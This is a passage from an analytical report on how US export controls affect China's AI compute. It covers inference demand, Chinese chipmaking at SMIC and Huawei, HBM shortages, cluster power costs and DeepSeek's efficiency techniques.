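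U.S. policy matters most at first, because it can take effect within months, while a chip factory takes years to build. By 2030, China's compute relative to the United States also depends heavily on Chinese chip production. With slow production, China would have about 6% as much compute as the United States under strict enforcement and 20% under the transactional policy. With fast production, it would have 20% and 33%. If the American total is similar in each case, then starting from the 6% case, either access to American chips or faster production of its own would give China extra compute equal to about 14% of the American total.

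Both scenarios assume that Washington can close the unofficial routes, which it has not managed so far. Rhodium Group itself thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely, partly because officials will worry about Chinese retaliation.

### Why the shortage shows first in inference

A lab trains a model once but runs it again for every user. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), and producing a token takes about two. Running a model trained on 30 trillion tokens has therefore used as much compute as training it once the model has produced 90 trillion tokens. If 100 million people each receive 5,000 tokens a day, that takes six months. If they switch to a reasoning model that writes ten times as much, it takes 18 days.

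ChinaTalk similarly estimated that most demand comes from inference, which accounts for 77% of the minimum 558,000 H100e, while training accounts for only about 128,000. A lab short of chips can still concentrate what it has on one large training run, but that leaves fewer for its users.

Suppose that an H100 produces 2,000 tokens a second when it serves many users at once. A thousand of them could then produce 2 million. Demand rises and falls during the day, so suppose also that the chips run at 55% of capacity on average, the rate ChinaTalk used for inference. They would produce about 95 billion tokens a day (2,000,000 × 0.55 × 86,400 seconds). The number of people they could serve depends on what those people do:

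| Use | Tokens per user per day | Users per 1,000 H100s | H100s needed for 345 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short answers | 5,000 | 19 million | 18,000 |
| Ten answers with long reasoning | 50,000 | 1.9 million | 180,000 |
| An agent that works for hours | 5 million | 19,000 | 18 million |

The last column uses the monthly audience of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, as reported by Everlyn and colleagues. China has plenty of chips to give all these users short answers. But if only 5% of them used agents this heavily, they would need about 900,000 H100s, almost a third of all the compute in ChinaTalk's count. Agents need somewhat less compute than the table implies, because many of their tokens are text they read, which takes less compute to process than text they write. Even so, the shortage should limit agents much more than ordinary chat.

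Measuring computing power in H100e probably exaggerates China's difficulty with inference, because it does not account for the H20's fast memory. Counting each of the 1.5 million H20s in China as a full H100 for inference would add about 1.3 million H100e to the amount shown in the table of channels. These chips help meet existing demand, but Chinese firms have been able to buy very few of them since April 2025.

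Labs also use inference to develop new models. Existing models write training examples, known as synthetic data. Labs also train models to reason by having them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. A lab that uses more of its chips to serve customers therefore has fewer for building its next model, but if it turns customers away, it loses revenue it could have spent on compute.

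Signs of this squeeze in China include Zhipu's rationing of its coding product and the complaints from Chinese AI leaders that Feith cited. Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, drew attention to how much computing power Chinese labs were renting. That August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS had since begun mapping which Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips overseas.

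Training may be suffering too. Moonshot usually goes about six months between major releases but expects to need a year or longer if it loses its overseas compute entirely, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). According to the same report, American safeguards against distillation had already delayed Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and the new chip rule could push its release into 2027. These forecasts come from people at companies that might benefit from looser rules, and they concern a restriction only a week old. Still, they are evidence against ChinaTalk's view that Chinese labs probably can't use rented foreign chips for large-scale training.

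### Whether open weights get round the shortage

Chinese labs can reduce their need for inference chips by letting other companies run their models. Many publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can download and run the models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the American lead in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. For example, a customer can use Kimi K3 on an American company's Nvidia chips without using any computing power from Moonshot, its developer.

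The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The November rule covers compute provided to companies headquartered in China, so it does not seem to stop an American firm from running a downloaded Chinese model for its own customers.

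When a cloud company runs a lab's model, it collects the customer's payment, and the lab earns nothing unless its licence requires a share. Foreign hosts are also less useful for customers inside China, where limits on sending personal data abroad can keep the work on domestic servers. The lab also still needs its own chips for the experiments, synthetic data and training runs for its next model.

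## Whether the controls sped up China's own chip industry

The compute gap in 2030 depends heavily on how many AI chips China can make at home. American controls may have raised that number by giving Chinese chipmakers customers and political backing, or lowered it by keeping advanced chipmaking machines out of their factories. Finding out would require comparing China's chip industry today with the one it would have had without the controls.

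The answer depends on whether one counts only the 2022 rules or also the earlier controls and the threat of more. In April 2018 Washington restricted sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to replace American technology, although YMTC did not yet face any significant American controls. China would still have had that head start without the 2022 rules, but it might not have had it without any threat of controls from 2018 on.

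### Captive customers

Chinese officials pressed companies to buy Chinese chips for decades, but most buyers preferred foreign ones because they were better. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls succeeded where this pressure had failed, because companies that might lose their foreign supplier had their own reason to test local chips. This gave Chinese designers demanding customers, which subsidies had not done.

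Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market rose from under 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025, according to Kumar and Sahu. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* cites the research firm IDC's finding that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of about 4 million AI cards in 2025, Chinese companies 1.65 million and AMD 160,000. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* reports that Huawei led the Chinese companies with 812,000, followed by Alibaba's chip unit with 265,000. Buyers have switched to Chinese chips mainly for inference. They still want Nvidia's chips for training, and China had to roll back demands that they use Chinese ones.

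The 41% reflects the abilities of Chinese chip designers more than those of Chinese factories. Until 2024 Huawei used a shell company to obtain more than 2 million chips illegally from TSMC in Taiwan, according to AI Frontiers. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of what it shipped that year. His estimate may have been too low, but chips from TSMC probably explain much of the difference.

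In August 2026, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market that year. Beijing created some of the captive demand for Chinese chips itself by discouraging companies from buying the H200, though it might have been less determined to do so if the controls hadn't shown it the danger of relying on American chips.

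### Why share can rise while chips stay short

Chinese companies' market share can jump without any growth in their production. If they shipped 1.65 million cards in 2026, the same number as in 2025, while foreign shipments fell from 2.36 million to 183,000, their share would rise from 41% to 90%, even though total shipments would fall by more than half, to 1.83 million. Chinese output has probably grown since 2025, but the forecast share alone is not enough to determine by how much. Market shares also leave out the chips that Chinese firms smuggle in or rent abroad.

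There is good evidence that supply is short. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices. SMIC's profit nearly tripled from a year earlier, to $479 million. One would expect these results when a protected industry gets more orders than it can fill.

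SMIC's sales set another record in the third quarter, at $3.19 billion, with 90.8% coming from China. But its co-chief executive credited demand for power-management, memory and controller chips, according to Ma (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. SMIC doesn't need its most advanced process for most of these chips, so its record sales are weak evidence that it is making many more AI processors.

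### What Beijing was doing anyway

China's drive to replace foreign chips goes back at least to a 2006 science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for the industry, usually called the Big Fund, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 programme set detailed targets. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, puts the fund's first phase at about $20 billion and its second, which began in 2019, at $28 billion. A third phase in 2024 raised about $47 billion. CSIS's localization paper estimates total public funding at $150 billion, roughly three times what the American CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised for chip manufacturing.

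The first two phases of the Big Fund came before the October 2022 rules, so the rules can't have caused them. The rules might be why the third phase was so much larger, though the second was also larger than the first. Spending is a poor measure of success. Chinese factories supplied about 30% of the chips China used in 2025, against a target of 70%, and Asia Society describes billions of dollars lost to waste and fraud.

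A 2024 review by the investment research firm Bernstein found that China had not advanced fastest where the controls were strictest, as one might expect if they were driving progress, according to CSIS's equipment study. China was likely to beat its 2015 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials, and the complexity of each technology predicted progress better than the controls did. China also came to dominate solar cells, where the United States had not restricted exports of manufacturing equipment. One weakness of this evidence is that Washington deliberately restricted the technologies China would find hardest to replace, so China would probably have progressed slowly in them with or without controls.

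### What SMIC can make without EUV

Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, reports that SMIC's most advanced known process, N+3, packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, without EUV machines. TSMC began mass production with N6 in about 2020. N+3's finest wires are even closer together than those in Intel's much newer 18A process, but 18A fits far more transistors into the same area. Energy efficiency also matters, because a data centre full of less efficient chips needs more electricity for the same work. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes a teardown which found that a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 was still much less energy-efficient than its foreign rivals.

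Low yield, meaning that only a small share of the chips work, is a more serious problem for volume. Outside estimates are rough. Kumar and Sahu give a yield of 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process. Asia Society cites reports of a yield about one-third of TSMC's and estimates that the process costs 40% to 50% more. If that extra cost is per silicon wafer, before accounting for defective chips, each working chip costs about 4.2 to 4.5 times as much as TSMC's (1.4 × 3 to 1.5 × 3).

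SMIC can also make more working chips without new machines by raising its low yield. A factory that raises its yield from 20% to 40% doubles its output of working chips. Yields improve with practice, so orders from captive customers could help SMIC increase output even if it never got another foreign machine. This is probably the best argument that controls on chips have increased China's production of advanced chips as well as its demand for them. These gains are limited, however, because multi-patterning keeps SMIC's yield below 100%.

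In the AI Frontiers scenario, EUV machines make SMIC second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips, and SMIC's Western rivals expect lower profits and invest less. They have already done so in ordinary chips, where China could buy the equipment it needed. If that scenario is even roughly right, better machines would have helped SMIC far more than captive customers have.

### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

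Chinese companies supplied between 9.6% and 15% of the chipmaking equipment that China bought in 2023, depending on the estimate. CSIS's localization paper reports that their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Their share reached 40% in equipment for etching, which carves patterns into silicon, and for depositing thin films on it. The toolmaker Naura reportedly supplies 60% of one type of furnace on SMIC's 28 nm production line.

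The 35% share, which the paper says beat a Made in China 2025 target of 30%, covers chipmaking equipment of every kind. The 2015 document set that target for equipment that makes chips at 20 to 14 nm, as quoted in CSIS's equipment study. Most of the gains were probably in machines for older processes. The share may also have risen partly because Chinese factories had stockpiled foreign machines and then bought fewer of them.

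Lithography is much harder. China's 2015 plan called for domestic production of EUV machines before 2030, and scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines. That is a considerable achievement, but a prototype that needs secondhand parts is still far from a machine that factories can order and run every day.

Research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly after 2015, both before and after the controls. Growth slowed after 2021, so the figures don't show a boom that began with the controls. It may have slowed because the 2022 rules cut these companies off from American parts and experts, or because their customers were stockpiling foreign machines. CSIS considers both explanations plausible and doesn't think the data are enough to choose between them.

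### The Tianhe-2 ban

At first glance, an earlier American ban seems to have backfired. Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine with Intel processors, had been the world's fastest supercomputer since 2013. In 2015 the US government refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade because it believed China was using the machine for nuclear weapons research. In June 2016 another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It ran entirely on Chinese-designed processors and was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2.

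The ban can't have caused much of this, because most of the work on TaihuLight's processor must have come before it. Engineers need years to design a processor, and the Sunway line already included a supercomputer with Chinese chips in 2011.

The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is better evidence. Its builders replaced some of the Intel chips with their own processor, and by 2018 the upgraded machine was nearly twice as fast as the original. The ban seems to have delayed them by about two years and led to another domestic chip. But TaihuLight needed only about 41,000 processors and the state paid for them, so cost and yield mattered little. China's AI companies need millions of chips at a price they can afford, and Chinese factories now face much tighter restrictions on equipment than they did then.

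### What happened to companies under controls

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that controls can stimulate innovation. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with possible military uses. BIS had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only goods in the dropped categories.

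Research spending rose by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3% at the affected companies, relative to the others. The companies' imports of the restricted goods from all countries combined fell by more than half, so they hadn't just switched to other foreign sellers. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the restricted goods, though from a low base. The comparison is imperfect because BIS kept the goods with the greatest military value and considered whether China could buy them elsewhere. Few of those goods were probably as hard to copy as an EUV machine, and a patent doesn't show that a company can make a product in volume.

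Studies of the Entity List give less support to the idea that controls backfire. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, compares listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones. Listed companies' patent applications fell by 9.9%, or 14% after adjusting for quality, and all of the decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors. Patenting rose modestly in the fields that supply ideas to the restricted ones, which fits what Liu and colleagues found among suppliers.

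In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026), Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa studied the finances of 149 companies on the U.S. Entity List between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced their revenue by 58% on average and their employment by 33%, relative to similar companies, but didn't make them significantly more likely to become insolvent. The sample is small because most of the 1,227 listed firms lacked enough data, and a company that moved its business to an unlisted affiliate would wrongly appear to have shrunk. Results also varied a lot between companies. SMIC, for example, has been on the list since 2020 and is earning record revenue.

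Studies disagree on whether companies spend more on research after being put on the US Entity List. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched companies over 2015 to 2022 and found no increase. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that research spending and patent applications rose at companies traded on Chinese stock exchanges. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that research intensity rose 16.58% the year after a listing. Intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise because revenue falls. If revenue fell by 35%, the first-year drop that Albertson and colleagues estimate, a 16.58% rise in intensity would mean that research spending had fallen by about 24%. The two studies cover different companies, so spending may not have fallen, but a rise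 in intensity alone can't show that firms did more research.

The clearest pattern across these studies is that controls tend to hurt the companies they target and help the Chinese companies that can replace the lost supplies. In AI, Huawei and SMIC gain customers, but the controls also target them, which makes it harder for them to use the opportunity.

### Controls on chips and controls on tools

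Controls on chips increase demand for Chinese substitutes, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many of those substitutes Chinese factories can make. Bonnet and colleagues estimated the effects of both using monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024. American controls reduced American chip exports to China by about 21% but had no statistically significant effect on American exports of chipmaking equipment. Equipment exports from the other producing countries rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, partly because Chinese factories were buying ahead of Dutch and Japanese restrictions.

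Until 2024, Chinese chipmakers had a more protected market and could still buy most kinds of equipment, which probably sped up China's production of ordinary chips. Bonnet and colleagues found that total Chinese chip production grew during the controls, but they attribute this mainly to factories planned years earlier, and their data don't separate advanced chips from ordinary ones.

For AI processors, by contrast, the controls have probably reduced China's output. SMIC already has more orders for advanced chips than it can fill, so extra demand helps mainly by funding better yields and new factories, while a shortage of good chipmaking machines limits output directly. Still, China probably makes more advanced AI chips today than it would have if the United States had restricted only the equipment and kept allowing chip sales.

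### What would settle it

The most useful missing figures are the number of advanced chips SMIC makes each month and the share that work. If output kept growing after SMIC had installed all its stockpiled foreign machines, Chinese equipment would have to be successfully taking the place of foreign equipment. If output levelled off, that would suggest the earlier growth had depended on the stockpile.

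If Beijing let companies buy H200s freely, the result could show how much China's chip industry has relied on customers who couldn't buy foreign chips freely. If orders for Huawei's chips collapsed, the protected market would have been essential to Huawei's growth. If SMIC's advanced production lines stayed full anyway, the controls on chips would have helped China's industry less than their critics believe.

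## Whether volume, large clusters and cheap power can offset weaker chips

Huawei is responding to the controls by making many weaker chips, linking them tightly enough to work as one machine, and accepting a larger electricity bill. Eric Xu, one of its leaders, calls this a "group army" approach, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes how chip production might increase. SMIC would double its capacity, and Huawei would join several smaller dies (single pieces of silicon) in one package, since smaller dies are easier to make without defects.

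### Two gaps that multiply

In a 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips Huawei and Nvidia would make that year and how much compute those chips would provide:

| 2026 output | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

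Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as powerful, so Nvidia ships about 26 times as much compute. To match that with its current chips, Huawei would have to make about 39 million a year.

Raising chip output can also mean lowering each chip's performance. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip of 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while its predecessor, the 910C, had two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to raise yield, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. The 950 has about half the computing power of an H100. At the low precision that newer chips use for inference, Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 petaflops (million billion operations per second), compared with 2 for the 950.

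Epoch AI expects this gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, close to McGuire's forecast of 17. That ratio corresponds to Nvidia's coming Rubin chip, at 35 petaflops, against Huawei's Ascend 950. But in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Huawei's (2026) figures for a system of 4,096 chips imply about 3.9 petaflops each, which would narrow the gap to about 9 times. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, so an earlier launch may not mean many more chips.

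### Why memory is the tightest limit

Huawei's 2026 output depends heavily on memory that it can't count on getting again. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips that each source of memory could support. Converting those numbers into compute, at about 0.5 H100e for a 950 and 0.79 for a 910C, gives:

| Chip | Likely source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary Chinese memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
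| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Foreign HBM accounts for about 43% of the compute and Chinese HBM for 14%. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls, and that supply should run out in 2026. The smuggling figures are speculative.

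Half of the chips don't use HBM. Inference has two stages. The model first reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic because it can process many tokens together. It then writes its answer one token at a time, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth. Huawei sells the 950PR, with slower memory, for reading prompts and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which can write answers. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They thought slower memory was unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale. Splitting the work between two chips partly gets around that problem.

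HBM is difficult to make because it requires good memory dies, a base die to route signals in and out of the stack, and packaging that binds the dies together. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* finds different bottlenecks in each. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, also has little commercial reason to hurry. In early 2026 it sold almost entirely ordinary memory, which was then more profitable than HBM, and had an operating margin of about 70%. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that it devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, partly because of government pressure.

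The shortage has pushed up prices. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) found that Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market. Huawei's quoted price for a 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000).

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, giving it nearly 200 times as much compute in total. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11 times by 2028 as CXMT expands, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte to grow to 9 times. Nvidia would still have about 100 times as much compute, and Huawei's weaker chips would contribute almost as much to that gap as its shortage of memory. Even with as much HBM as Nvidia, Huawei would have only a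 ninth as much compute in 2028.

Huawei could pair more logic with each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it would then need more wafers from SMIC. Smuggling HBM would help but would not close the gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, it would produce about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

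### How CloudMatrix 384 links its chips

Linking chips can help a lab use more of the compute it has, though it doesn't add to the country's total. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many, and fast links keep those chips from waiting for each other. Nvidia's NVL72 puts 72 chips in one rack and connects them with copper cables. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 Ascend 910C chips in 12 racks, with four more racks of switches. It uses optical fibre between racks because copper can't carry such fast signals that far.

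*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow, describes the design. Each group of eight chips has seven switches, which connect to a second layer of switches in the separate racks. The second layer has enough capacity for every group to send data at full speed at once. Bandwidth between groups is less than 3% lower than within a group, and the added delay is less than a microsecond.

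The test of the system used DeepSeek-R1, a model made up of many specialised parts called experts, only a few of which process each token. It ran on 256 chips, with 96 reading prompts and 160 writing answers. For writing, each of the 910C's two dies held a single expert, so no expert had to wait for another on the same die. Each chip wrote 1,943 tokens a second, 89% of a published result for an H100, though the 910C has about 76% of an H100's computing power at the precision used.

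These are good results for a weaker chip, but the H100 dates from 2022, and the comparison came from Huawei and used different batch sizes. Output fell to 538 tokens a second when each user had to get a token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50. The tests also covered only inference. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

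By September 2026, customers had deployed more than 1,000 of Huawei's 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each were a full-size system with 384 chips, together they would contain at least 384,000 chips, equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100s.

Chips are harder to link in larger systems. Huawei planned to connect 8,192 Ascend 950s, but it showed a system of 1,024 in October 2026, and Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) gives 1,024 as the previous maximum. The new Ascend 960 system connects 4,096. Epoch AI explains that at 8,192 chips, Huawei can't give every chip a full-speed path to every other, so distant chips share links that may become congested. For some models, software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements that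 would show how well this works, such as the bandwidth between two halves of the system.

### The electricity bill for equal compute

The whole of CloudMatrix 384, including networking and storage, draws about 559 kilowatts, according to Shilov, in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* gives the computing power of both systems:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
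|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit petaflops | 300 | 180 |
| Total power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per petaflop | 1.86 kW | 0.81 kW |

Huawei's system draws 3.9 times as much power and does 1.7 times as much arithmetic, so it needs about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the ratio at 2.5. The causes include the older manufacturing process and the 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Huawei's Ascend 960 system converts the signals much closer to the chips, which Huawei says saves more than 550 kilowatts across 4,096 chips.

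Suppose a Chinese company wants the computing power of one million H100s (one million H100e), or 989,000 petaflops at 16 bits. It would need about 1.84 gigawatts with CloudMatrix systems, compared with 0.80 with Nvidia's. Over a year of continuous use, the extra 1.04 gigawatts would add up to about 9.2 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $730 million at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

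The chips cost far more than the extra electricity. The company would need about 1.27 million 910Cs, which would cost $21 billion at the September 2026 price of 110,000 yuan (about $16,400) each. The extra electricity would add only about 3.5% of that each year. China can also supply the power. Patel and colleagues note that since about 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has.

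Cheap power therefore makes inefficient chips worth running, but it can't replace missing ones. If the government gave this company free electricity, the company would save about $1.3 billion a year. That would buy 79,000 more 910Cs and increase its compute by about 6%, if Huawei could supply them. Power would matter more if American companies had Nvidia chips they lacked the electricity to run, because that shortage would offset part of China's shortage of chips.

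### The best case for the offset

Huawei's chips compare much better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, and bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text. Epoch AI calculated that Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 might offer the same bandwidth per dollar, assuming prices of $20,000 and $40,000. Reuters later reported a price of about $37,000 for the 950DT, which would give it only about half the B300's bandwidth per dollar. But companies in China can't legally buy the B300, and if they pay smugglers 1.5 to 2 times the $40,000 price, the two chips again offer roughly equal bandwidth per dollar. Chinese buyers may therefore have good reason to choose Huawei if they can get its chips.

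Patel, Kourabi and colleagues think Chinese factories could make many more processors than Huawei has memory for. In 2025 they expected SMIC's advanced lines to handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, of which 20,000 would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies a month. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but 300,000 at most with Chinese HBM alone.

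Five million 910Cs would provide as much computing power as about 4 million H100s, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual output. That would greatly increase China's supply, but it would still be only about 17% of Nvidia's. SMIC may also have had less spare capacity than estimated, since fifteen Chinese chip designers were competing for its 7 nm lines by 2026.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors into the same area without finer lithography, and most of the tools for bonding two layers are not export-controlled. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and hotter. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone dies work, the same defect rate would leave only 12% of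 the largest AI dies working. Both layers of a stack must work, so about half of two-layer phone chips would work (0.7 × 0.7), but only about 1% of two-layer AI chips.

Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans stacked chips for 2028, with much denser layers. The technique might keep Huawei from falling further behind, but Huawei could catch up only if Nvidia ran into trouble.

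### Milestones to watch

The Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory and 2.4 times the 950's bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026). An on-time launch would show that Huawei can keep to its plans, but how many chips it ships matters more. Each 960DT needs three times as much memory as the 96-gigabyte 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate, so the Chinese HBM for 240,000 of the older chips would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs.

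Teardowns showing Chinese HBM in large numbers of 950DTs would be better evidence that China can offset its weaker chips. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026, and Huawei had not named its supplier. *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Huawei will present a design with twice the data-pin density of its Korean rivals' current products, but a design doesn't show that a factory can make it. If Huawei's output instead fell in 2027 after its foreign memory ran out, that would support the view that memory limits its production.

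The most convincing evidence that large clusters can offset weaker chips would be a frontier model trained from start to finish on thousands of Huawei's Ascend chips, with figures for how much of their computing power the training used. On volume, Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia will produce more than 20 times as much computing power in 2028 as Huawei can with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), even at the extremes of its confidence intervals. If Huawei reached a twentieth of Nvidia's output that year without foreign memory, volume would be making up for weaker chips better than Epoch AI's forecast allows for.

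## What DeepSeek V3 and R1 showed

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab run by the hedge-fund founder Liang Wenfeng, released the language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek said V3 cost only $5.6 million to train. Nvidia's share price fell about 17% after R1 came out, apparently because investors thought AI companies might need fewer chips.

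Many people took this as proof that the export controls had failed. More than two years after the first rule, a Chinese lab had come close to the best American models with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers were learning to use limited compute more efficiently.

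### How V3 saved compute

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways of getting more out of each chip. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 257 subnetworks called experts. One processes every token, and the model selects eight of the other 256 for each token. V3 therefore needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic per token of a model of the same size that uses all its parameters.

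DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six calculations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

V3 also needs less memory when generating text. A model stores numbers about each earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new one. A model of V3's dimensions with standard attention (the mechanism that relates tokens to each other) would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 compresses these to 576, which is 57 times fewer. This mainly makes inference cheaper, because a chip can serve more users at once.

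Labs usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so the engineers gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor. They also found that the H800 rounded running totals too coarsely, so they moved the totals to more precise circuits at regular intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

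The slow links between chips were harder to deal with. V3's experts sit on different chips, and the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that lets the chips send data for one batch while calculating on another. It also sent each token to at most four servers, because the links between servers carried less than a third as much data as the links inside them. On each chip, 20 of the 132 processing units handled communication instead of training the model.

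### How R1 learned to reason

To make R1, DeepSeek trained V3 to solve problems by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model attempted each problem 16 times, and a program checked the answers. The training method, group relative policy optimization, then compared each attempt with the others by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation.

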